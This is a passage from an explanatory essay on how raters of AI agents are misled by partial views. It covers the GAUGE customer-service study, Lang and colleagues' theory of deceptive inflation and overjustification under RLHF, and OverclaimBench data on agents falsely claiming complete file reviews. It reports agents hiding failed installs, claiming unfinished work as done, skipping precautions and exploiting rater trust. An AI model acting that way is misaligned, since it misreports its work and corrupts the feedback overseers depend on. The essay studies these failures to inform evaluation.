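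Raters who compare two agents side by side often see what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. When one agent asks before overwriting a file and the other doesn't, the one that asked will look wise if the file turns out to matter, but may look slow and timid if nobody needed it. A rater who reads the whole transcript can also be swayed by the result, and may forgive an agent for deleting a folder without checking it because the folder happened to be empty. Training raters to look at the process may not be enough, given how poorly the students' principles predicted their ratings.

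### Effort as a sign of quality

People often treat effort as a sign of quality. Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt named this the effort heuristic in 2004, after finding that people rated a poem, a painting and a suit of armour more highly when they believed the work had taken longer to make. Effort mattered more when quality was hard to judge. The evidence has since weakened. In *“The Effort Heuristic” Revisited*, Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) reproduced the second experiment's result, with paintings, but not the first's, with the poem. A revised attempt at the first experiment gave mixed results.

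There is better evidence that people value a service more when they can watch it work. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) had 266 people search for flights on a simulated travel website. One group got results instantly, and the rest waited between 10 and 60 seconds. Some of those who waited saw only a progress bar, while others also saw a changing list of the sites the service was searching and the fares it had found. Everyone got the same flights, but those who saw the list rated the service's value at 5.36 out of 7, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar.

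In a second experiment, 118 people each tried two sites, one that gave instant results and one that made them wait. When the slower site displayed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, the figures were 42% and 23%.

People can rate a service higher even when they believe it did less work. In another experiment, some people read a list of about 100 sites that the service was going to search, then waited 30 seconds. On average, they estimated that it had searched 53 sites, while people who watched the search estimated 28. The watchers rated the value of the service at 5.13 and the readers at 4.49. Buell and Norton's explanation is that people who see effort feel grateful for it and want to give something back. If so, an agent's visible effort could raise its rating without changing what the rater believes about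 the run.

Actual effort had less influence. When the service searched 36 sites instead of 3, people noticed but did not rate its value significantly higher. Among those who watched the search, the average rating was 5.16 for 36 sites and 4.65 for 3. But the experiment had only 116 participants, so it may have been too small to detect a real difference.

Showing the work can also backfire. In the last experiment, 280 people used a simulated dating site that presented each of them with a "perfect match". The compatibility score was always 96.4%, but the photograph varied. These are the ratings from people who waited 15 seconds, and from those who didn't wait:

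| Photograph | Watched the search | Saw only a progress bar | No wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 4.06 | 3.05 | 3.34 |
| Unattractive | 2.47 | 3.23 | 3.24 |

Watching the search made a good result look better and a bad one look worse. An agent that streams its progress to the user may therefore get more credit for a decent report, and more blame for a poor one, than an agent that works silently. The effect depends on the result the user can see, so streaming will probably still earn the agent more credit when the report looks finished but relies on a calculation the agent skipped.

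People seem to read effort even into an AI's delay. Messerschmidt and Nov (2026) studied the response times of AI assistants. NYU Tandon's article on the research, *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, reports that many users took a pause as a sign that the system was "thinking" and believed more care had gone into its output. They will sometimes be right, since a model that reasons for longer takes longer to answer, but a busy server can cause the same pause.

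Many assistants now also display their intermediate reasoning. Developers present this as transparency, but Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues point out in *Explaining Too Much* (2026) that it has been unclear how people use the reasoning to solve problems. By analogy with the travel site, a long display could raise ratings even among users who don't read it.

Whether visible effort is a good cue depends on why the agent needed it. A log with 200 commands might come from an agent that checked every file, or from one that repeated the same failing command for an hour. Being on display can change how people work. Buell, Kim and Tsay (2015) found in *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* that employees who could see their customers felt more appreciated and were more willing to exert effort. A progress display gives no reason to expect the same of a software agent.

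### Pleasant conversations that failed

A friendly, clear and confident agent is easy to mistake for a successful one. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a study from Amazon, compared people's ratings of customer-service conversations with what the agents had achieved. The tasks came from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an AI model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. Software judges the agent's success, mainly by checking whether the company's database ended up in the required state.

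Three people each rated the same 150 conversations from 1 to 7. They saw only what the customer would have seen, without the agent's tool calls, and didn't know which agent they were rating or whether it had succeeded. In 86 of the conversations, or 57.3%, the agent had failed. The panel was satisfied with 40 conversations, meaning an average of at least 5, and the agent had failed in 23 of those, or 57.5%. Knowing that the panel was satisfied was therefore no help in predicting success. Four other ratings did no better:

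| What the panel rated | Correlation with success | Failures among conversations with a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | −0.147 | 57.5% |
| Respect and tone | −0.118 | 63.6% |
| Clarity | 0.085 | 56.5% |
| Perceived helpfulness | −0.129 | 63.3% |
| Willingness to return | −0.168 | 61.7% |

A correlation of 0 means no relationship. The five ratings were closely correlated, so together they measure little more than one general impression.

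Panel members were told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and warned that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. They could therefore give a conversation 6 out of 7 while suspecting that the agent had failed. Satisfaction was a poor substitute for success in this sample, but the study did not measure whether the raters believed the agent had succeeded. The rating of perceived helpfulness is the closest measure, though it doesn't directly answer the question "Did the agent do what the customer asked?"

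The sample was also small. With 40 satisfying conversations, a standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 42% to 72%, so satisfaction could have been somewhat informative or somewhat misleading. The correlation rules out a strong positive relationship more firmly.

In one of the failed conversations, a customer asked how many T-shirt options there were and wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to a purple, small, V-necked polyester shirt. The agent verified his identity, listed the options and reported, "Both modifications have been completed successfully." The customer left satisfied, and the panel gave the conversation 5.5. But the agent had left one of the pending orders unchanged. Twelve of its 13 tool calls were correct, and nothing in the conversation showed that one was missing.

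### Broken agents and a conversation cut short

The conversations came from 12 configurations of a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bodhwani and colleagues deliberately impaired four of them by cutting off the agent's messages after a set number of tokens (words or parts of words), limiting the number of steps in a conversation, or ending the conversation at the first error. The success rates below come from all 720 conversations, and the satisfaction ratings come from the panel's sample.

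| Configuration | Success rate | Panel's average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Eight working configurations | 62% to 68% | 3.24 to 4.67 |
| Messages cut at 96 tokens | 20% | 2.94 |
| Messages cut at 72 tokens, at most 12 steps | 2% | 3.12 |
| Messages cut at 48 tokens, stop at the first error | 0% | 2.69 |
| At most 6 steps | 0% | 4.64 |

The panel marked down the three agents whose messages broke off. But it liked the agent with the six-step limit better than all but one of the working configurations, although that agent never completed a task. Its conversations stopped partway through, but each message read as helpful. As with the unfinished clips that Knox and colleagues studied, the raters may have given the agent credit for the result it seemed to be heading toward. Each configuration contributed only about a dozen conversations to the panel's sample, so these averages are rough.

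The panel's satisfaction correlated slightly negatively with success. If the panel disliked the most visibly broken agents, and those agents nearly always failed, the correlation should have been at least slightly positive, so the panel must have tended to prefer failures among the remaining conversations. This is possibly because an agent can fail a task by being too generous. For example, a refund that company policy forbids pleases the customer but leaves the database in the wrong state. The simulated customers' personalities also added noise. An automated rater that imitated a shopper gave average scores 1.2 points apart to conversations with anxious customers and those with sceptical ones, although the agents succeeded equally often with both.

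Bodhwani and colleagues found a similar gap in 50 graded mathematics tutoring conversations from another benchmark, SimulatorArena. People had rated 31 of these at 8 out of 10 or higher, and 12 of the 31 (38.7%) were incorrect. This is a worrying number of errors, but it doesn't show that the ratings were uninformative. The study gives no overall failure rate for comparison, and it could be anywhere from 24% to 62%, depending on the other 19 conversations.

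In the study's tutoring example, unlike the missed T-shirt order, everything needed to spot the error was on the screen, so showing more of the run would not have helped. The problem asked how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor worked out that one player makes 30 passes, which gives 330 in total, but then confirmed 165 as the answer. The human rating was still 10 out of 10.

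### Two automated judges

Companies often use language models instead of people to rate agents. Bodhwani and colleagues tested two kinds of automated judge on about 3,700 conversations with 25 agents. The agents failed in 40.2% of these conversations.

| | Supervisor | Shopper |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge saw | The full transcript, with tool calls and the customer's goal | Only the conversation |
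| Role | An operations supervisor deciding whether the agent is safe to release | An ordinary customer who has just finished the chat |
| Main question | Did the agent follow policy and resolve the task? | How did the conversation feel? |
| Failures among conversations it approved | 20.0% | 32.7% |
| Chance of scoring a random success above a random failure | 73% | 49% |

The risk of failure was half as high when the supervisor approved, while the shopper's scores distinguished successes from failures no better than chance. The shopper was a reasonable stand-in for the human panel, since automated ratings of this kind correlated with the panel's at about 0.83 to 0.85. It could give agents of similar ability very different scores depending on their manner. One version of Qwen3-32B succeeded 37% of the time and scored 5.60 out of 7, while a version of Llama-3.3-70B succeeded 33% of the time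 and scored 2.76.

Bodhwani and colleagues' comparison can't establish their conclusion that access to evidence determines how reliable an evaluator is, because their two judges differed in what they saw, whom they imitated and what they assessed. The judge imitating a shopper might still have rated how the conversation felt if it had seen the tool calls, and the judge imitating a supervisor might have caught some failures without them by asking whether the agent had done everything the customer wanted. A test of visibility alone would need two judges with the same role and question, only one of which could see the tool calls.

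Seeing the tool calls was not enough, either. The supervisor gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7, although the record it saw lacked a change the customer had requested. Of the conversations it approved among the panel's 150, 47.6% had failed, only modestly below the overall failure rate of 57.3%. It ranked the 25 agents almost correctly, with a correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates were less than 10 percentage points apart, it preferred the worse one 31% of the time.

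Satisfaction was sometimes informative. In a smaller test with 216 retail conversations, the agents failed 68% of the time overall but 53% of the time when the automated shopper was satisfied. With a different model playing the shopper, the figures were 79% and 70%. A pleasant conversation can therefore be weak evidence of success in one setting and no evidence in another, and a rater who sees only the conversation has little way of knowing which setting applies.

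## Calculating what training on such ratings rewards

Training on ratings from partial views rewards an agent for runs that look valuable to the rater, whether or not they are. If we know what the rater believes, we can calculate when this teaches the agent to hide failures and when it teaches it to waste effort on proving its successes. These calculations use a model that Lang and colleagues built for AI agents, but with formulas in place of human raters. Most of the human evidence here comes from a separate experiment with videos of a simulated self-driving car.

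### From a log to a reward

In the main example, an agent installs a graphics card's drivers and then CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the card. The rater sees only a log. The agent can add a short instruction to the install command to discard error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace in the log.

The return of a trajectory is its total value to a rater who could see all of it. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point and installing CUDA is worth 10. A failed CUDA installation costs 5 points, plus a penalty r if the agent hides the failure. With r = 1, the main outcomes are:

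| What happened after the drivers were in place | What the log mentions | Return |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Drivers and CUDA | 11 |
| Agent skipped CUDA | Drivers only | 1 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | Drivers and a CUDA error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers only | −5 |

A log that mentions only the drivers could mean a skipped step or a hidden failure. The rater therefore judges it by an average of the possible returns, weighted by the rater belief B:

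Apparent return = Σ B(trajectory | view) × return(trajectory)

If the rater thinks the two explanations are equally likely, the apparent return is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5), or −2. The rater then compares runs X and Y with the same logistic function that appears in the models of unfinished clips:

P(X preferred to Y) = logistic(β × (apparent return of X − apparent return of Y))

The number β describes how consistently the rater picks the run that seems better. With β = 1, the rater prefers the run with the hidden failure to the one with the logged error 88% of the time, because −2 is better than −4. A rater who saw everything would prefer it only 27% of the time, because −5 is worse than −4.

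The mistake enters training because standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw the whole trajectory. It therefore converts an 88% preference for the run with the hidden failure into a 2-point advantage, when that run is worth 1 point less than the other. With unlimited comparisons, it recovers the apparent return of every run, up to a shared constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. The agent is then trained to maximise the apparent return. Lang and colleagues show that the same thing happens with direct preference optimisation, a popular method that doesn't use a separate reward model.

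The truly best agent makes good runs as likely as possible, but the agent that gets the best ratings makes the rater believe as strongly as possible that its runs were good, as Lang and colleagues explain in a blog post about the paper.

### Two errors and two failures

A run's overestimation error is how far its apparent return is above its true return, and its underestimation error is how far its apparent return is below its true return. Each error is zero otherwise. When the rater gives −2 to every log that mentions only the drivers, a hidden failure has an overestimation error of 3, and a skipped step has an underestimation error of 3.

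An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions. Averaging each error over the runs that a policy produces gives the policy's average errors, and comparing these with a reference policy, normally the truly best one, reveals two kinds of failure:

| Failure | What happens to the rater's error | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive inflation | Average overestimation rises | Average apparent return rises |
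| Overjustification | Average underestimation falls | Average true return falls |

Overjustification is a problem because the agent gives up more useful work to keep the rater better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets their advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the meeting to plan what to do next. If they spend the full hour explaining it, the advisor learns more about the work, but the student gets no guidance on what to do next.

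Suppose every answer is either right, with a value of 1, or wrong, with a value of 0, and the rater is always certain. The average overestimation error is then the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and the average underestimation error is the share that are right but rejected. If training raises the acceptance rate from 60% to 75% while the share of right answers stays the same, the extra approvals must come from accepting more wrong answers, rejecting fewer right ones, or both. Lang and colleagues cite an experiment with trained language models in which raters accepted more wrong answers.

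### Why at least one failure must occur

The central theorem concerns two agents, one that is truly best and one that gets the highest ratings. If neither is best by both standards, the highest-rated agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best agent.

The proof is short. For any run, subtracting the underestimation error from the overestimation error gives the apparent return minus the true return. The same holds for averages:

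Average overestimation − average underestimation = average apparent return − average true return

The agent that earns the best ratings has a higher apparent return than the truly best agent and a lower true return, so its apparent return minus its true return is larger. This difference equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so raters must overestimate the agent more on average or underestimate it less. Higher overestimation together with the higher apparent return is called deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation together with the lower true return is called overjustification.

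The theorem assumes that the view is deterministic, so the same trajectory always produces the same view. A log viewer that shows a random tenth of the lines breaks this assumption, and the system may then learn something slightly different from the apparent return. The theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons and training that finds the best policy for the learned reward. These two assumptions favor RLHF, because they rule out too little data and poor training as causes of the failure.

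The proof works for any two agents when one has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the other, even if neither is the best possible. An evaluator can therefore apply it to two versions of a real agent.

More data can fail to help when the error has another source. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a related case in which the learning system, not the rater, has to infer what happened. Their bound on the system's error includes one term that vanishes as comparisons accumulate and another, due to the system's inaccurate model of the world, that remains however many comparisons people make.

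The theorem doesn't give the size of either failure or imply that the rater will overrate the agent. Suppose a thorough clean-up of a server is worth 10 points but leaves the same log as deleting important files, which is worth −100. A light clean-up is worth 5 and leaves the same log as a slightly lighter one worth 4. If the rater considers the two explanations of each log equally likely, the thorough clean-up appears to be worth −45 and the light one 4.5. Training then favours the light clean-up, which is underrated but only half as valuable as the thorough one. The numbers are invented, but they follow an example in which Lang and colleagues show that an underrated agent can still fall short of the best and an overrated agent can still be the best available.

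### When a clean log may hide a failure

In the CUDA example, the result depends on the rater's suspicion, s, which is the probability they give to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the drivers. Hiding errors and logging them have different results only when the installation fails. A logged failure is worth −4. A hidden failure produces a log that looks like a skipped step, so its apparent return is 1 − s(5 + r). Training favours hiding when

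1 − s(5 + r) > −4, which means s < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6 (about 83%). A rater who is 80% sure that a clean log hides a failure will still reward the agent for hiding it, because the 20% chance of a real success makes the log's expected rating slightly higher than that of an admitted failure. A rater who deducts more for hiding a failure needs less suspicion to discourage it. The threshold falls to 50% if the rater deducts 5 extra points instead of 1, and to 20% if the rater deducts 20.

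The threshold doesn't depend on how often the installation succeeds, even though attempting to install CUDA is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than a third of the time. The table gives average returns with r = 1 for policies that differ only in what the agent does after installing the drivers.

| Chance that CUDA installs | Policy | True return | Apparent return at 50% suspicion | Apparent return at 90% suspicion |
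|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Skip CUDA | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Try it and log errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | **3.5** |
| 50% | Try it and hide errors | 3 | **4.5** | 3.3 |
| 10% | Skip CUDA | **1** | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Try it and log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| 10% | Try it and hide errors | −3.4 | **−0.7** | −2.86 |

When the installation succeeds half the time, a suspicious enough rater leads the agent to learn the right behaviour, which is to log errors. This happens at 90% suspicion. At 50%, the agent learns to hide errors, and the rater overestimates its work by 1.5 points on average, which is deceptive inflation.

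When the installation succeeds only a tenth of the time, no level of suspicion works. The agent should skip CUDA, but a rater who is suspicious of clean logs will penalise it for that. At 90% suspicion, the agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail and to log the error, because the logged error shows that it isn't hiding anything. Its true return falls from 1 to −2.5. This is overjustification, since the rater no longer underestimates the agent but gets a worse result.

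Making raters less suspicious doesn't help either. An agent that tries to install CUDA and hides errors produces either the same log as an agent that skips the step or a log that shows success. It therefore always gets higher ratings than the agent that skips, even if the rater considers a hidden failure catastrophic.

### When a clean log may hide a success

The other example reverses the problem. The agent installs Python, worth 1 point, and then tries to install NumPy, a numerical package worth 5. A failed attempt loses 1 point and always appears in the log. By default, a successful installation leaves no message, so a log that mentions only Python could mean that NumPy was installed or that the agent never tried to install it. The agent can also turn on verbose logging, which records successes in long messages that the rater would rather not read. The agent loses r points for these messages.

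Here the result depends on the rater's trust, t, the probability they give to a silent success. An agent that skips NumPy always produces the clean log, which has an apparent return of 1 + 5t. An agent that uses verbose logging leaves no doubt. If the installation succeeds with probability p, its average return is p(6 − r), because a failure cancels out the point for Python. Training favours skipping when

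1 + 5t > p(6 − r), which means t > (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5.

With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the threshold is 30%. The average returns are:

| Policy after installing Python | True return | Apparent return at 10% trust | Apparent return at 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 1 | 1.5 | **5.5** |
| Install it quietly | **3** | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Install it with verbose logging | 2.5 | **2.5** | 2.5 |

A trusting rater teaches the agent to claim it did the installation without doing anything, while a distrustful rater teaches it to fill the log with proof, which loses it half a point on average. If the installation succeeds 90% of the time instead of 50%, the agent gains more from doing the work, and the threshold rises to 70%.

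Quiet installation is the right behaviour, but it never gets the highest rating. Skipping NumPy always produces the clean log, while quiet installation produces that log when it succeeds and an error message when it fails. Quiet installation could get the highest rating only if the rater preferred an error message to a clean log. Lang and colleagues give a simpler case, with three possible actions, in which no pattern of preferences between views would lead the agent to the right action.

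The two kinds of failure can also occur together. At 90% trust, skipping NumPy is mainly deceptive inflation, since the rater overestimates its return by 4.5 points. But it also meets the definition of overjustification, because the rater underestimates quiet installation by 0.25 points on average, and skipping NumPy removes that error while lowering the true return from 3 to 1. The agent isn't displaying anything in this case, so the formal definition covers more than needless display.

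### What if the rater knew the agent?

The thresholds exist because the rater interprets a clean log the same way no matter which agent produced it. For the ideal rater, who knows the agent's policy and environment and reasons perfectly, the average apparent return equals the average true return.

In the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success, suppose the rater knows that the agent always hides errors. Half of the logs show a success and are worth 11. The other half mention only the drivers, so the rater infers a hidden failure and values them at −5. The average is 3, which is the agent's true return. An agent known to log errors averages 3.5, so the honest agent gets the higher rating. Knowing the agent's behavior also leads to the right ratings in the NumPy example, where a clean log is worth 6 if the agent always attempts the installation and 1 if it always skips it.

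The general proof follows the same reasoning. For each view, the rater expects the average return of the runs that actually produce it. Averaging these expectations over all views, weighted by how often each view occurs, gives the average return of all the runs.

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) work out what a person needs to know to form accurate beliefs of this kind. If the agent's policy is fixed, knowing that policy and the rules of the environment is enough. If the policy changes from round to round, the person can instead know where it started and how it updates. Well-calibrated probabilities over the possible policies are also enough. The result holds even if the agent blocks part of the person's view, which makes the person less certain but doesn't make their probabilities wrong.

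Real raters lack this knowledge, and the developers may too. The agent also changes during training, often in response to the ratings. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) points out that developers collect preferences and test the reward model before reinforcement learning begins, and that the reward model becomes less reliable as the agent moves away from its original behaviour.

This delay matters even if the original ratings were perfect. Suppose raters correctly understand that the current agent skips CUDA whenever the log mentions only the drivers, so they value such a log at 1. A reward model that learns this value will later give 1 point to a hidden failure worth −5, and the agent can discover this during training without any rater seeing such a failure.

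*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) describes another way an agent can benefit from a rater who reasons well. In its model, an evaluator who knows something about the answer tries to identify which of two AI systems is better informed. If each system's reward depended mechanically on the evaluator's belief that it was informed, the uninformed system would have an incentive to give moderate answers, because these are more likely to agree with what the evaluator knows.

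### Hiding bad luck without meaning to

An agent may also learn to hide things that were not its fault. Lang and colleagues prove this with an abstract example, adapted here into an invented story. An agent works on machines, half of which have a damaged disk. The return is 2 points for a run on an undamaged machine and −10 for a run on a damaged one. The agent can repair some of the damage, which raises the return to −8, but the repair leaves a line in the log. Otherwise the logs from damaged and undamaged machines are identical.

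Suppose the agent never makes repairs and the rater knows this. Every log looks the same, and the rater correctly values each at −4, the average of 2 and −10. Now suppose the agent tries a repair. The rater sees the damage in the log and gives the run −8 instead of −4, although the repair raised its true return from −10 to −8.

| Policy | True average return | Average rating while the rater expects no repairs |
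|---|---|---|
| Never repair | −4 | **−4** |
| Always repair | **−3** | −6 |

The rater makes no mistake about the current agent, yet the ratings discourage it from improving. If the rater came to expect repairs, they would take a log without one as a sign of a sound machine, worth 2, and the agent that makes repairs would get its true average of −3. But the rater would have to change their expectations before the agent had a reason to change its behaviour. The ratings therefore need to be accurate for behaviour the agent might switch to, as well as accurate on average.

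Conversely, if the hidden starting condition happens to be very favourable, the agent may do something mildly harmful because doing so reveals that condition to the rater.

In the story, repairs lower the reward, so training makes them rarer, even if the agent has no wish to mislead anyone and no idea that a rater exists. Lang and colleagues still call such behaviour deceptive because it systematically creates false beliefs and earns a higher reward by doing so, but they state that their definition doesn't involve intent.

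An agent can conceal information from a rater even when the two have the same goals. Emmons and colleagues show that an assistant that fully shares a person's goals must sometimes choose an action that gives the person a less informative view. This can happen when the choice of action itself communicates something more important that only the assistant knows.

### How well the assumptions hold

Lang and colleagues tested their thresholds by training agents on the choices of a simulated rater. Their program calculated the exact probability that this rater would prefer one run to the other in each of 28 pairs, learned a reward from these probabilities and found the best policy for that reward. They repeated this with different penalties and levels of suspicion or trust. In the CUDA example, the agent's behaviour changed exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy example, it matched the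 formula in all but four cases, where the agent used verbose logging but the formula predicted that it would skip the installation.

These experiments confirm the arithmetic, but they can't show that people choose this way, because the simulated rater was built to follow the model. Real raters may reward an agent because they are grateful for visible effort or found it pleasant to deal with, without believing that it achieved more. If they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as some laptop buyers did, no set of apparent returns can reproduce their preferences.

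The examples are also tiny. The CUDA example has seven states and eight possible trajectories, so it is easy to write down a probability for each trajectory. Nobody can do this for every possible history of a real computer. People think about a few features, such as whether the program works and whether the agent deleted anything. This makes it hard to calculate thresholds for real tasks. It affects the theorem less, because the proof needs only one apparent return for each view, however the rater arrived at it.

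The reason for the partial view also makes little difference. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the model to evaluators who lack the time and capacity to assess a full trajectory. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that such evaluators will cover less of the work as agents become more capable, because longer and more complicated runs contain more to check. The paper assumes this in its model and does not measure it. If the assumption is right, thresholds from today's agents may not apply to later ones.

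The calculations treat the rater's beliefs as fixed, but people's beliefs about an agent can change quickly. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed one group a video of a simulated self-driving car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos in which the car drove legally, faster in one and more cautiously in the other.

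The analysis included 46 people per group and used only the answers in which they were extremely confident. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen the good drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. Still, one video was enough to change some preferences. These participants were thinking about what the car might do next, not about what it had hidden, so applying the result to clean logs is an extrapolation. If suspicion is just as easy to change, an agent's early successes could lower a rater's suspicion below the threshold at which training begins to reward hiding failures.

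Dandekar and colleagues also simulated what happens when such beliefs are wrong. On a grid with cliffs, an agent that could carry out its plans perfectly earned an average of 7.92 points when the simulated rater knew this, but only 1.71 when the rater assumed that 30% of its moves would be random. The right belief was usually best, but for an agent whose moves were random 10% of the time, a rater who assumed perfect control produced a better result than one who knew the true figure.

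The assumption that fits today's agents least well is that the view depends only on the state of the environment, not directly on what the agent does or says. Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out agents that report their own results, but we can extend the CUDA example to include them. Suppose the installation fails and the agent can either admit it, for a return of −4, or claim success. If a false claim is as bad as a hidden failure, its true return is −5. A rater who thinks the claim is true with probability h sees an apparent return of 11h − 5(1 − h). This exceeds −4 when h is above 1/16, so a rater who gives the false claim even a 7% chance of being true will rate it above the admission.

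A rater can avoid this by checking the claim, but only if the check is reliable. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result about agents that answer questions. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a capable agent can learn to predict, the agent's best policy is to give the answer the evaluator will accept, even when the agent's best guess is different.

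## Deciding which rater errors an agent could exploit

Some rater errors give an agent nothing to exploit, because they lower its ratings or depend on things it can't change. Four tests help to separate these from the errors that training could teach an agent to use:

1. Does the error raise the agent's rating?
2. Can the agent influence the cue that misleads the rater, or the view in which the cue appears?
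3. Is doing so cheaper for the agent than doing the work?
4. Does the error survive when raters get feedback on how the runs turned out?

An agent can exploit an error in this sense without knowing that it exists, because training reinforces whatever earns higher ratings.

How often raters check the log determines whether an agent scores better by exploiting their error than by doing the work. Suppose a rater gives 10 points to a file review that seems complete and 4 points to one that admits to a gap. Reading the remaining files would lose the agent 3 points, because its developer penalises long runs. The rater checks the log in a share q of the runs and gives no points for a false claim. A full review then earns 7 points, an admission earns 4, and a false claim of full coverage earns 10 × (1 − q) on average. The false claim scores highest when q is below 30%. If the agent can't read the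 remaining files, perhaps because they're corrupted, its only honest option is to admit the gap, and the false claim scores higher than that whenever q is below 60%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why raters need to check more often when the work is hard or impossible.

Feedback matters because raters who discover a mistake will stop rewarding it. But they may discover it too late if the developer has already trained a reward model on their earlier ratings.

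### Applying the tests to seven errors

The answers in this table are judgements. The answers about ratings and feedback mostly extrapolate from experiments in which people judged numbers, films or products rather than agents. The answers about influence and cost follow from how agents work.

| Rater error | Does it raise ratings? | Can the agent influence it? | Is that cheaper than the work? | Does it survive feedback? |
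|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection neglect | Yes, if the visible part is better than the rest | Yes, if the agent picks what to report | Usually | Yes, in Enke's number task |
| Censoring | Only if the limit hides bad values | Seldom, since the platform usually sets the limit | Sometimes, if stopping early looks like finishing | Unclear, but people judge better once they see the hidden values |
| Charitable reading of silence | Yes | Yes, if the agent writes the report | Yes | Not if raters soon learn what the silence hid |
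| Event completion | Yes, if the imagined step was worth doing | Partly, through what it does before and after the gap | Only if the result looks the same without the step | Unclear; warnings didn't prevent it, but practice on one repeated question helped |
| Trust in narration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear; probably not if someone checks the claims |
| Outcome bias | Only after a good result | Partly, by taking risks that usually pay off | Yes, for precautions that seldom matter | Probably, since learning the outcome is what causes it |
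| Displayed effort | Yes, if the result looks good | Yes, unless the platform fixes the display | Usually, though longer runs cost more | Unclear |

Raters' tendencies to read silence charitably and to trust the agent's narration look the most exploitable. Both favour the agent, and an agent that writes its own report can easily leave out a line or add one. The main obstacle to exploiting them is feedback to raters, but contractors who spend a few seconds on each comparison seldom get any.

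Selection neglect is just as exploitable when the agent chooses the sample, for example when it tries a fix five times and describes only the attempt that worked. If software picks the log lines by a fixed rule, the agent can't control the selection but may still benefit from the rule, as the robot hand did from a camera it couldn't move. We therefore need to ask both who controls the view and what the agent can do within it.

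Outcome bias can teach an agent to skip precautions, mainly when something also limits how much a bad outcome can lower the rating. Suppose making a backup takes time worth 1 point, and one run in 50 goes wrong in a way that loses 100 points without a backup. Backups then prevent an average loss of 2 points per run. A rater who judges only by results will still teach the agent to make backups if they see every disaster and deduct the full 100 points. But if the rating scale caps deductions at 10 points, skipping the backup lowers the rating by an average of only 0.2 points and saves 1 point in time, so the agent does better on average by skipping it.

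Displayed effort is harder to assess. The travel-site experiments suggested that people reward visible work partly out of gratitude. If so, feedback may not help, because the gratitude doesn't depend on a false belief.

Event completion probably matters less than most of the other rater errors. The agent usually doesn't choose where a recording skips ahead, and it gains only from skipping steps whose absence leaves no visible trace.

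### Errors that lower ratings or are out of the agent's hands

Several rater errors make an agent look worse than it is. For example, a rater may overestimate how often an agent fails if the log viewer keeps every error line but few routine ones. An agent can't gain by causing such rater errors, but it can gain by preventing them. This is often useful, as when an agent that has run the tests learns to say so. It does harm when the agent gives up real value to reassure the rater, which is called overjustification, or when it hides signs of a problem without fixing it. With that log viewer, an agent that prints fewer error messages will look better whether or not it makes fewer errors.

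Other errors inflate ratings, but training can't teach an agent to exploit them because the agent's behavior doesn't cause them. For example, raters may overlook failures that a company left out of its highlight reel, or underestimate run times because the platform applies a time limit. These errors still distort rankings and purchases, and a company can exploit them even if its agent can't. Agents may become able to exploit some of them as they take on more work, since an agent that prepares its own demonstration can choose the recordings.

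### Reviews that agents left unfinished

Agents often write the kinds of report that charitable and trusting raters would reward. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured this with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review jobs released in September 2026. The agents had to audit a billing service, check the security of an infrastructure configuration, decide whether a payments service was ready for release, vet mathematical proofs, and plan a software team's next round of work. Each job involved 100 to 519 files, few enough to fit in the models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped the review. The researchers did not break any tools, withhold any files or give the agents a reason to hide anything.

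Software searched the record of each run and counted a file as covered if the agent had received even one line that appeared only in that file. Reading by subagents, helper agents that some of the models started, also counted. A language model then sorted the reports on incomplete reviews into admissions, which disclosed that the review was incomplete; omissions, which didn't mention the gap; and overclaims, which falsely claimed full coverage.

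The test covered 12 models, with 20 runs of each job per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. In 774 of them (67.9%), the agent missed at least one file entirely. The agent falsely claimed full coverage in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Admission | Omission | False claim |
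|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
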